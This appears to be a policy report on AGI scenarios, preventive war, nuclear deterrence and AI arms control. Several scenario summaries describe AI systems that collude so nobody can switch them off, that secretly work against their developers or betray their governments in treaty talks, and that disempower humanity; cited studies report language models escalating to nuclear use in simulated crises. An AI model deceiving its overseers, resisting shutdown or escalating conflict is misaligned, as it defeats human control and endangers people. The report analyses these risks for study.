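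In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident, such as a malfunction that wrecks critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens their data centres to international monitors. The United States and China both sign but secretly continue development. Because the checks are patchy, each side looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as an unexplained scientific breakthrough or a jump in economic growth. Pavel and colleagues classify this scenario as "halted", although development has only slowed.

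They call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both complied, yet each is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. Some simple arithmetic shows what inspectors would have to achieve. Suppose that secret work is worth G to a state, that the others detect it with probability p, and that detection costs the state L. If nothing else matters to that state, cheating pays when

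G > pL.

If a government gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if caught, inspectors must catch more than a quarter of violations to make cheating unprofitable. If AGI becomes more valuable over time, the gain from cheating rises, and inspections that were once good enough may be too weak a few years later. Both governments in the scenario distrust their own AI, which helps the treaty by giving them some reason for restraint even when they aren't being monitored.

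The other four futures are worse, at least from the US point of view. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and easy to copy, and states struggle against companies, criminals and political radicals who also have it. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China uses AI to watch its population and to give its leaders honest advice, which dictators rarely get from subordinates, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. In "The AGI Coup", a few companies deploy AI too hastily. Their systems cooperate with one another, and governments and armies come to depend on them so heavily that nobody can switch them off. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is falling permanently behind and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

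After each scenario, Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions behind it. The practice comes from assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners ask what must hold for a plan to work and then look for signs that it is failing. Readers who reject a scenario can then say which assumption they think is wrong. The team concedes that the scenarios may share the blind spots of AI experts, who made up most of the people they interviewed.

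### Five dangers that cut across the scenarios

A planner can also start from the dangers and look for them in every future. The day before the Ottawa workshop, Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced an AI equal to a million of the best programmers. The testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper that he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The five problems are:

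- Wonder weapons, where AGI suddenly gives one state a decisive military capability, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's forces.
- Systemic shifts in power, where AI changes the economic, military or social foundations of national strength without any single decisive weapon.
- Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction, where AI supplies the knowledge that amateurs lack.
- Artificial entities with agency, where AI systems act on goals of their own and threaten global security.
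- Instability, where the pursuit of AGI leads states into a crisis or war, whether or not anyone ever builds it.

Several of these can occur in the same future. "Precarious Precipice" combines a possible wonder weapon for finding submarines, better access to biological weapons for amateurs, and an arms race. A scenario built around one memorable disaster can make such combinations easy to miss, along with the side effects of a remedy. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, includes his warning that progress on one risk could make another worse. For example, a government might move AI development into a few guarded sites to keep dangerous models from terrorists, and a rival could easily take that for the start of a secret weapons programme.

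### Other accounts of the years to 2030

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the five scenarios selected through the process described earlier, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether automated AI research brings rapid progress and whether one developer dominates.

In "Plateau", developers run short of good data and progress slows by late 2026, which doesn't fit METR's measurements from that year. American and Chinese defence analysts conclude that AI will not give either side a decisive edge, and talk of an arms race fades. One ending is a calm period of useful, modest products. In the other, a company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, a group of researchers removes its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack companies and cities. The United States, the European Union and China then pass matching laws against publishing models trained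 with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about a tenth of what the largest models in the story used in 2026. The rivals adopt this common rule even though AGI hasn't arrived and they don't trust each other, but they do so only after the attacks, and nobody can recall the copies already on the internet.

In "Big AI", a few firms control AI agents that everyone depends on, while China lags because it lacks hardware. In one of its endings, the firms are so powerful that governments can no longer challenge them. The other scenarios are "Arms race", "Diplomacy" and "Take-off".

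The UK Government Office for Science first outlined its five scenarios for 2030 in 2023. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who owns it, how widely people use it, and how states relate to one another. In one, AI falls short of expectations, and in another it disrupts the workforce. A third, the "Wild West", has many moderately capable systems and a lot of misuse. Of the two most advanced futures, one has powerful but unpredictable models that anyone can obtain, and the other has a system that may be close to AGI but that nobody can prove is safe. The scenarios are more useful for domestic policy than for questions about war, because the military balance is only a small part of them.

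*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a storyline that splits in two. A fictional American company automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. In autumn 2027 the company finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. AI systems advise both governments and arm both countries. They then negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts down the suspect system and brings in outside experts, and the government combines the leading American companies' computing power. The company builds AI it can control, but China's AI remains untrustworthy and secretly betrays its government in negotiations with the American AI. The result is a world government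 led by the United States, in which a few people hold enormous power.

In both endings, the United States and China make a deal that is fraudulent, because the AI systems that negotiate it have aims the governments don't know about. Few other scenarios consider this problem. If governments rely on AI to draft a treaty or check compliance, they need some way to trust the AI as well as the other side. The story's early dates have had a mixed record, but this problem doesn't depend on its timetable.

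### What small and middle powers can do

Most countries will not build AGI, and the scenarios rarely cover them. Canada has produced much of the work that does. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, argues that having no AGI of its own is a reason for a country to plan for it. There is a good case for that view, since such a country can't choose when AGI arrives or on what terms. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) gives Canadian officials four scenarios meant to make them question their assumptions. The Dutch institute Clingendael uses three "Plausible Tomorrows" to help imagine AI's risks to the national security of the Netherlands, where unequal access to advanced AI is already a concern.

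Such countries' strongest source of bargaining power is their role in the supply chain. The United States can't by itself keep advanced chips from its adversaries, because firms in allied countries make essential parts and machines. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only manufacturer of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies", American success depends on these allies, who could ask for access to AI or a say over its use in return. In "The New '90s", the United States needs them much less, so they have less bargaining power and take what it offers.

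Countries outside the alliances may get offers from both sides. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East with surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. A small state that accepts may gain useful services, but it could find it hard to leave later. Such states do better in "Plateau", because they can run AI on their own computers using models that anyone can download and adapt. Europe also catches up in that scenario, and the best company in one member state nearly matches the leading American and Chinese companies.

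Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the AI powers refuse to cooperate, small and middle powers should start work on an agreement that the AI powers could join later. They could test monitoring methods, agree on how to report AI accidents, or draft the text. This would not force the United States or China to sign, but a frightening accident might leave only weeks for negotiation, and a finished draft would then be very useful.

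The remaining option is defence at home, which countries can pursue without others' agreement. Secure networks, paper records and practice in running essential services without the internet would help against both ordinary cyberattacks and a rogue AI. They would not help much against a state with a controllable superintelligence, if it were as powerful as "Hyperpower" supposes. Smaller countries would therefore have to bargain before anyone had such a superintelligence.

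### The scenarios on four governance paths

The table shows which path we judge each scenario to be closest to. If AI escapes human control in a scenario, we classify that scenario by how states behaved beforehand, because they govern little afterwards.

| Set and end date | Scenario | Variables | Military outcome | Governance outcome | Nearest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2030 | AI Stall | Little progress, controllable, many developers | Cheap autonomous weapons, superpower balance holds | Pressure for rules on autonomous weapons | Managed rivalry |
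| | Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI, mostly controllable, many developers | A breakthrough could undermine deterrence | Few limits unless governments act together | Unrestrained rivalry |
| | Hypercompetition | Superintelligence, controllable, two or more owners | High risk of war, possible standoff | No settled rules between the owners | Unrestrained rivalry |
| | Hyperpower | Superintelligence, controllable, one owner | One actor can defeat all others | One actor sets the rules | Dominance by one power |
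| | Rogue ASI | Superintelligence, uncontrollable | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | Human government ends | Unrestrained rivalry |
| Pavel and colleagues, no date | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | Several developers, favours the US | US and allies widen their lead | Shared Western rules and export controls | Dominance by one bloc |
| | Cold War 2 | Several developers, favours US adversaries | Parity, risk of accidental war | Hardly any coordination | Unrestrained rivalry |
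| | The Wild Frontier | Many developers, weakens both sides | Non-state groups gain dangerous capabilities | Controls fail | Unrestrained rivalry |
| | The Corked Bottle | Several developers, halted | Secret military work | Treaty with patchy checks | Managed rivalry |
| | The New '90s | One leader, favours the US | US superiority | US decides who gets access | Dominance by one power |
| | Authoritarian Advantage | One leader, favours China | US influence shrinks | Chinese systems and influence spread | Dominance by one power |
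| | The AGI Coup | One leading group, weakens both sides | Armies depend on AI they can't switch off | AI systems shape policy | Unrestrained rivalry |
| | Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader, halted | China may use force | No settlement over chips or AI | Unrestrained rivalry |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2029 | Plateau, calm ending | Slow progress, many developers | No decisive edge | Modest international safeguards | Managed rivalry |
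| | Plateau, chaotic ending | Slow progress, many developers | Waves of cyberattacks | Matching laws on open models | Managed rivalry |
| | Big AI | Capable agents, a few dominant firms | China lags | Firms rival governments | Dominance, by companies |
| *AI 2027*, 2030 | Race ending | Suspect AI stays in use | AI kills nearly everyone | Fraudulent treaty | Unrestrained rivalry |
| | Slowdown ending | Safer AI replaces it | US prevails | US-led world government | Dominance by one power |

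"The Corked Bottle" is the hardest to classify. On paper it is a verified agreement, but both main parties cheat and neither can reliably check the other, so in practice it is a managed rivalry. "Hypercompetition" could also become one if the owners reached a stable standoff.

Judging by their premises, the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms race" scenario fits unrestrained rivalry and its "Diplomacy" scenario is nearest to verified agreement. A take-off in AI research could lead to rivalry or to dominance by whoever is ahead. Among the British scenarios, the "Wild West" and the two with the most advanced AI are closest to unrestrained rivalry. The other two fit managed rivalry, because the AI in them gives governments little reason to go beyond existing arrangements.

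None of the 18 rows describes a working, verified agreement. The closest is the variant of "Precarious Precipice" in which governments stop AI development short of AGI, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota give it only a few lines. Yet many of the same writers recommend international limits with checks on compliance. It is easier to write a gripping story about a race than about successful inspections. *AI 2040: Plan A* is an exception, and one of the few scenarios that extend to 2040.

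### Which assumptions decide the outcome

A few assumptions separate most of these futures. If AGI needs enormous data centres, two states can dominate it, as in "Cold War 2". If it is cheap, the same rivalry leads to "The Wild Frontier". The difference comes from the cost of AGI, not from better treaties or wiser leaders. That cost also affects whether a treaty can work, because monitors can watch a few large data centres but not every office and basement.

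The assumption that superintelligence follows AGI almost at once is just as important. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use it to skip AGI, so none of their five futures includes a decade in which AI is as good as human experts but not far better. Such a decade could well include 2040, because a lack of chips, electricity or time for experiments might slow AI research however many copies of the AI are running. States would then probably face something like "Cold War 2", in which both sides have powerful AI but neither is omnipotent.

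"Effective omnipotence" is doubtful. Some Ottawa participants pointed out that a superintelligence would still need energy and supply chains, and that many global problems persist for lack of political will, which good ideas would not create. Armies would also have to learn to use whatever AI made possible. But a superintelligence might help them do that, and it would not have to solve every problem to win a war. If a lead in AI brings only a strong advantage, "Hyperpower" becomes an ordinary contest in which weaker states can still bargain.

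Governments' beliefs about advanced AI may matter before anyone knows whether they are correct. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China acts because it thinks it will soon be too late, and it could be wrong. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China, but not whether or when AGI will arrive. That is a sensible way to study rivalry, but governments will act on their own estimates of when AGI will arrive, and two governments with different estimates may badly misread each other.

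Most of these scenario sets stop at 2030, so their implications for 2040 are inferred. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that moving their date to 2027 or 2035 would simply shift the odds of each level of capability. But the rest of the world would also change in the meantime. By 2035, China might make enough advanced chips of its own, which would make two leaders more likely than one and remove the leverage that America's allies now have.

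If AGI or superintelligence arrives by 2030, the scenarios barely describe the years from then to 2040. A standoff that looks stable in its first year would have to last nine more. With a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of major war each year, the chance over ten years would be about 18 per cent, so a risk that seems tolerable for one year may not be tolerable for a decade. Only the assumptions of "AI Stall" extend to 2040, since it rules out AGI until 2050, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider that scenario unlikely.

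## Could a lead in AI upset deterrence and bring war between major powers?

In several of the scenarios, one nuclear power has a growing lead in AI over another. This could lead to war in at least three ways. The state that is falling behind might attack before it gets any weaker. Either side might fear that its nuclear forces would no longer survive a first strike. Or, if both sides rely on automated systems, a crisis might move too fast for their leaders to manage.

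### War now or weakness later

In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. War destroys much of what the two sides want, so a deal could leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon explained in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", that they may still fail to agree because nothing will make a rising state keep a promise to be generous once it is stronger.

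A simple model shows when this leads to war. Two states divide something of value, such as influence over a region, once today and again later. Today's stake is worth 1 and the future stake is worth W. The winner of a war takes both. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1 and a later war with the lower probability p2. War at either date would reduce its payoff by c.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect

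p1(1 + W) − c.

If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole stake, 1. Later, the rising state will offer only just enough to avoid a war, which is p2W − c. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + p2W − c.

The cost is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Even if its rival offers all of today's stake, the declining state fights when

p1 + W(p1 − p2) > 1.

Suppose the rival's AI will cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. If the future is worth as much as the present (W = 1), the left side is 0.8 and there is no war. If the future is worth three times as much (W = 3), the left side is 1.4 and the state attacks. The tipping point is a little below W = 1.7. AI could therefore make war more likely both by shifting the balance of power and by convincing leaders that whoever is ahead in ten years will stay ahead for good.

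The same condition helps explain why sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress. Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind in AI. If AI improves smoothly with spending, that state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves in jumps, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, attacking may look less harmful than waiting.

The cost of war cancels out only if the declining state would still be willing to fight later. With W = 3, a later war would win it 0.6 on average. If war costs more than that, the state would rather accept nothing later than fight, so peace is worth only today's stake of 1. Attacking today is worth 2 minus the cost of war, which is better than peace only if war costs less than 1. A nuclear war would cost far more. In the model, nuclear powers would therefore attack preventively mainly when their leaders think they can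 keep the fighting limited, that the enemy cannot retaliate, or that a smaller attack, perhaps on data centres, would slow the rival's AI without starting a war.

### Misjudged leads

The model assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, but real leaders have to guess them, and AI makes that harder. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race could end with a rival in front, a war, or AI that nobody controls. They point out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win.

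If each side puts its own chance of victory at 0.7, they can't both be right, since the two chances must add up to 1. But each will demand at least 0.7 of the stake, less its own cost of war, and no division can satisfy both unless their costs add up to at least 0.4 of the stake. Secrecy makes such errors hard to correct. A state that has broken into its enemy's command networks can't use this advantage in bargaining without revealing it, and the enemy will then fix the weakness. Rendall and his co-authors worry that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

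*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines the effects of this uncertainty. In his chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. But a mistaken belief can still lead to war, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed Iraq had weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

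In the same collection, Fearon sees one small benefit in this uncertainty. If neither side can be sure that its own systems are free of enemy software, both may hesitate to start any complicated operation. This restraint lasts only while both sides are unsure. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks and disable its opponent's networks might become bolder.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast the race to AGI should go. Kreps thinks that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's case depends on openness, but a race gives both sides good reasons to hide their work.

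Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. In the model, doubt about the rival's AI also makes the declining state less willing to attack. If it sees only an even chance that the AI will succeed, its expected chance of winning later is 0.35 instead of 0.2. With W = 3, the left side of the condition falls from 1.4 to 0.95, just below the level at which the state would go to war. Clear evidence of success could raise it above that level again, and Rendall and colleagues also think an attack most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

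China might not want to attack in any case. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies make the discoveries and then try to put them to better use. Spying would serve that strategy much better than bombing. War is more likely to start over Taiwan, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. An AI race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

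### Submarines and the ability to strike back

A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons has less reason to fear decline, so the risk of war depends largely on whether AI could take that ability away. Missile submarines survive because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues note that this concealment is central to deterrence for three NATO countries and Russia.

In their example, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress, so in 2040 navies would have the science otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's life. The navy has to settle the design long before it knows what sensors the submarine will face.

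The result depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. If AI does half the work ten times faster, but building sensors and testing them at sea takes as long as before, research as a whole is about 1.8 times faster. Navies in 2040 would then have the science they would otherwise have in 2048. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work by the same factor, they would have the science of about 2083. These figures describe knowledge, and a navy would still need years to build and install the sensors.

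A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and scientists are trying to use AI to pick out that signal from the background and combine it with other kinds of signal. Superconducting sensors can be extremely sensitive to such disturbances, but they need intense cooling. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make these sensors more practical at sea. AI shows promise in the search for one, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

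An attacker would also have to destroy the submarines, and at almost the same time. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. To have a 99 per cent chance of sinking all ten, it would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each. The chances may not be independent, though, because a new sensor that works against one submarine may well work against the others. Britain is more exposed than the United States because it normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol and has no land-based nuclear missiles or nuclear bombers.

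In his chapter, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. Besides the submarines, the attacker would have to find truck-mounted missile launchers, aircraft in the air and hidden weapons. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic test. More intelligence also doesn't supply missing information. For example, if a general chooses a patrol route by a private coin toss, no computer can predict the result. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining all the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer, especially if the defender uses many decoys.

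The defender has many other countermeasures. It can cut command systems off from outside networks and give officers printed tables of random codes. Its submarines could patrol large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. To get past missile defences, it could use more missiles, missiles that change course unpredictably, or a nuclear torpedo like Russia's Poseidon. It could even hide small bombs inside the enemy's country in advance.

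Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. He compares a nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win the auction. North Korea's population is 7 per cent the size of that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous, and an enormous advantage in AI might not change that.

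Rendall and his co-authors are less sure, and suggest that people guessing at a superintelligence's limits may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect the oceans to become transparent by 2040. On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case. But their argument applies mainly to threats against the vital interests of countries with nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first army to make good use of AI might seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear power considers less important.

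The countermeasures are also dangerous. A government that can no longer rely on contact with its submarines may let their captains launch without orders. Missiles programmed to fly without further contact can't be recalled, and hidden bombs can be stolen. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could increase both the risks and the expense. He thinks a planned first strike is less likely than one made in a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to attack.

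### Crises with less time to think

An example with invented numbers shows why time matters so much in a crisis. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 alarms out of 100 will be false. In a bad crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. If they were right, the same alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. But their estimate is the weakest part of the calculation, and they need time to question it.

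AI could give officers more time by checking alarms faster than people can, but the security dilemma may push governments to use the time saved to respond sooner. Rendall and his co-authors recall that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear retaliation. They think a weaker state losing ground might want something similar, even though most nuclear powers have said people will keep control.

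People who remain in charge can also trust a machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar group from the general public in several countries. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the software's advice. That is encouraging, but they were answering a survey, without the pressure of an incoming missile attack or a superior officer demanding an answer.

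Mueller is generally sceptical that wars start by accident, because he finds strong historical evidence that leaders choose to start them. But a leader can make that choice based on bad information, for example by ordering retaliation after a false warning of attack from software.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave when they play governments or advise them. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues began this research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which five models ran invented countries over a series of turns. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues also gave models and national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United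 States and China. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their answers. The models used in both studies are now obsolete.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models a single question, whether to invade, instead of having them play a game. He wrote five scenarios, including an attack on a self-governing island, and varied seven factors, such as the likely number of deaths and the chance of victory, in every combination. GPT-4o mini answered each of the 640 versions 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a definite invasion, and averaged 35. Strong public support at home raised the score by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23, while military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and foreign condemnation each lowered it by much less. Mostly the same factors affected other models' scores, but their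 averages ranged from 2 to 39.

In half the versions, Chupilkin also told the model that its opportunity to attack was about to close, which is roughly the situation of the declining state in the preventive-war model. The warning made no reliable difference in most of the scenarios, though it mattered somewhat more for the more advanced models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested what happens when an opponent can react. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program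 occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one.

| Model | Reached battlefield nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games, both after accidents) |

None of the models chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios themselves.

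These games seem to contradict Chupilkin's result. In all of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But they had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. They may have been following the scenario's cues, and perhaps repeating the strategy books they had learned from. If so, the games are poor independent evidence for theories of preventive war.

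*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) again used single questions, but on a much larger scale. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying the country in the leading role. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

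A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The share of nuclear recommendations, averaged over the models, was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the two countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

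GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on their design. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games that long, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent. The greater number of turns therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. Much of the rest is probably due to the active opponent, the deadlines and the need to win. The language a model reasons in can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a game in which a nuclear launch was always the winning move, and some of them recommended it far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

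None of these studies shows how a government would behave. Real leaders can call allies, negotiate in secret, ask for more information or wait, and they and their families may die in the war. Payne's games always produced a winner, whereas many real crises end in a compromise that each side can present as a success. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out common diplomatic moves. When they let the models reject the listed options in a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions.

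The experiments show that a staff officer should not rely on one answer from one model. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat one day and talks the next, when the facts have not changed, is unreliable even if both answers sound sensible. An army could reduce the problem by asking several models, repeating the question and rewording it, but a fast crisis may leave no time for that. Useful next experiments would have officers work with models, to test whether bad advice changes the officers' decisions.

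### If military advantage spreads slowly

Much of the fear of preventive war rests on the idea that a short lead in AI could transform the balance of power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that inventions such as electricity and the computer change the balance mainly through wide use across an economy, which takes decades. In his view, the country that benefits most is the one with enough ordinary engineers, technical schools and firms that can adopt the new methods, whether or not it invented them.

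Ding's cases include the United States and Germany in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemical research, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine production more widely. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips would make it the dominant economic power. But the United States adopted computers more widely across its economy, and Japan never overtook it.

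Fearon also expects armed forces to take time to absorb new weapons. He thinks the most important military effect of AGI may come from using it to make a whole defence industry more productive, which depends largely on a country's government and society.

If Ding is right, preventive war becomes less likely, because the speed of a decline matters as well as its size. In the earlier example, AI cut a state's chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.2 in one step. If the same drop came in ten equal steps, with a new bargain at each one, the state would lose only 0.03 each time. It would not attack at the first step unless the future were worth almost 17 times today's stake. The two states could keep adjusting their bargain as the balance shifted.

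Two objections to Danzig's argument about absorption also apply to Ding's. AI may speed up its own adoption, and cyberattacks require little adoption. Even if a lead in AI brings little power for ten years, a rival government may not believe that.

Ding's argument is a reason to track how many units, factories and repair yards use AI, rather than which company has the best model. It is reassuring about the years to 2030 but less so about 2040, because even slow diffusion could have shifted the balance by then.

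### Civil and proxy wars

Most research on AI and war is about the United States and China. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think this focus neglects civil wars, proxy wars and fights between smaller states. They ask whether such wars could be at least a tenth as important a source of catastrophe as great-power war. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

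Smaller wars can draw in great powers on opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the rate of smaller wars, the share that involve great powers, the chance that involvement leads to escalation, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers back opposite sides in a tenth of the 61 conflicts, that 2 per cent of those cases begin to escalate each year, and that diplomats defuse 90 per cent of them. The expected number of great-power wars would be about 0.012 a year, or roughly one every 80 years. If diplomats defused only 80 per cent, the expected number would double.

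AI could turn a proxy war into a direct war between major powers by flooding governments with convincing fakes, speeding up decisions or making it harder for a patron to deny that it was behind an attack. During the Cold War, deniability and delay gave the superpowers ways to back down. None of their proxy wars became a direct war between them, but Kempkey and her co-authors think this was sometimes only narrowly avoided and should offer little reassurance. Their present examples include Sudan, where six foreign states are involved, and India and Pakistan, which for the first time are each backed by a different great power.

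Armies also try out AI in small wars, and their allies and enemies learn from the results, which can speed up an arms race. Criminals and terrorists may learn too. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022, and people linked to cartels have since reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. The attacks had increased before those reports, and only human skill spread, with no sign yet of advanced AI. Fearon also worries more about individuals and small groups with biological or chemical weapons than about a disarming strike by a great power.

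Kempkey and her co-authors also suggest that a desperate government might hand important work to AI that it can't control, but they regard this as their most speculative claim. They estimated how likely a risk is to rise but not by how much, and they did not estimate the risk of great-power war for comparison, so the question of a tenth remains open. Their case for more research is still good, because governments can study these wars as they happen, while evidence about a war between AI powers comes almost entirely from models, games and scenarios.

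## How could military use of AI weaken international rules?

Common rules could reduce several of these dangers, but military use of AI makes such rules harder to agree on and enforce. A state that has a new weapon usually wants to keep it and hide how it works. It may also override limits that companies or regulators have set. Even when states want an agreement, inspectors may be unable to tell a military program from a civilian one.

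### States that already have the weapons

The best recent case is the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had by then agreed on elements of possible new rules but had left open whether the rules would be binding.

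Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to launch negotiations on a binding treaty and finish them within a year. More than 100 states were pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek account, puts the number at about 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed them.

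Russia resisted most openly. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union, which forced the talks into an informal format, and it later demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States wanted any negotiations to stretch over five years. Diplomats thought the American delegates were at least looking for wording that everyone could accept. But РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that at an earlier meeting in Geneva, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

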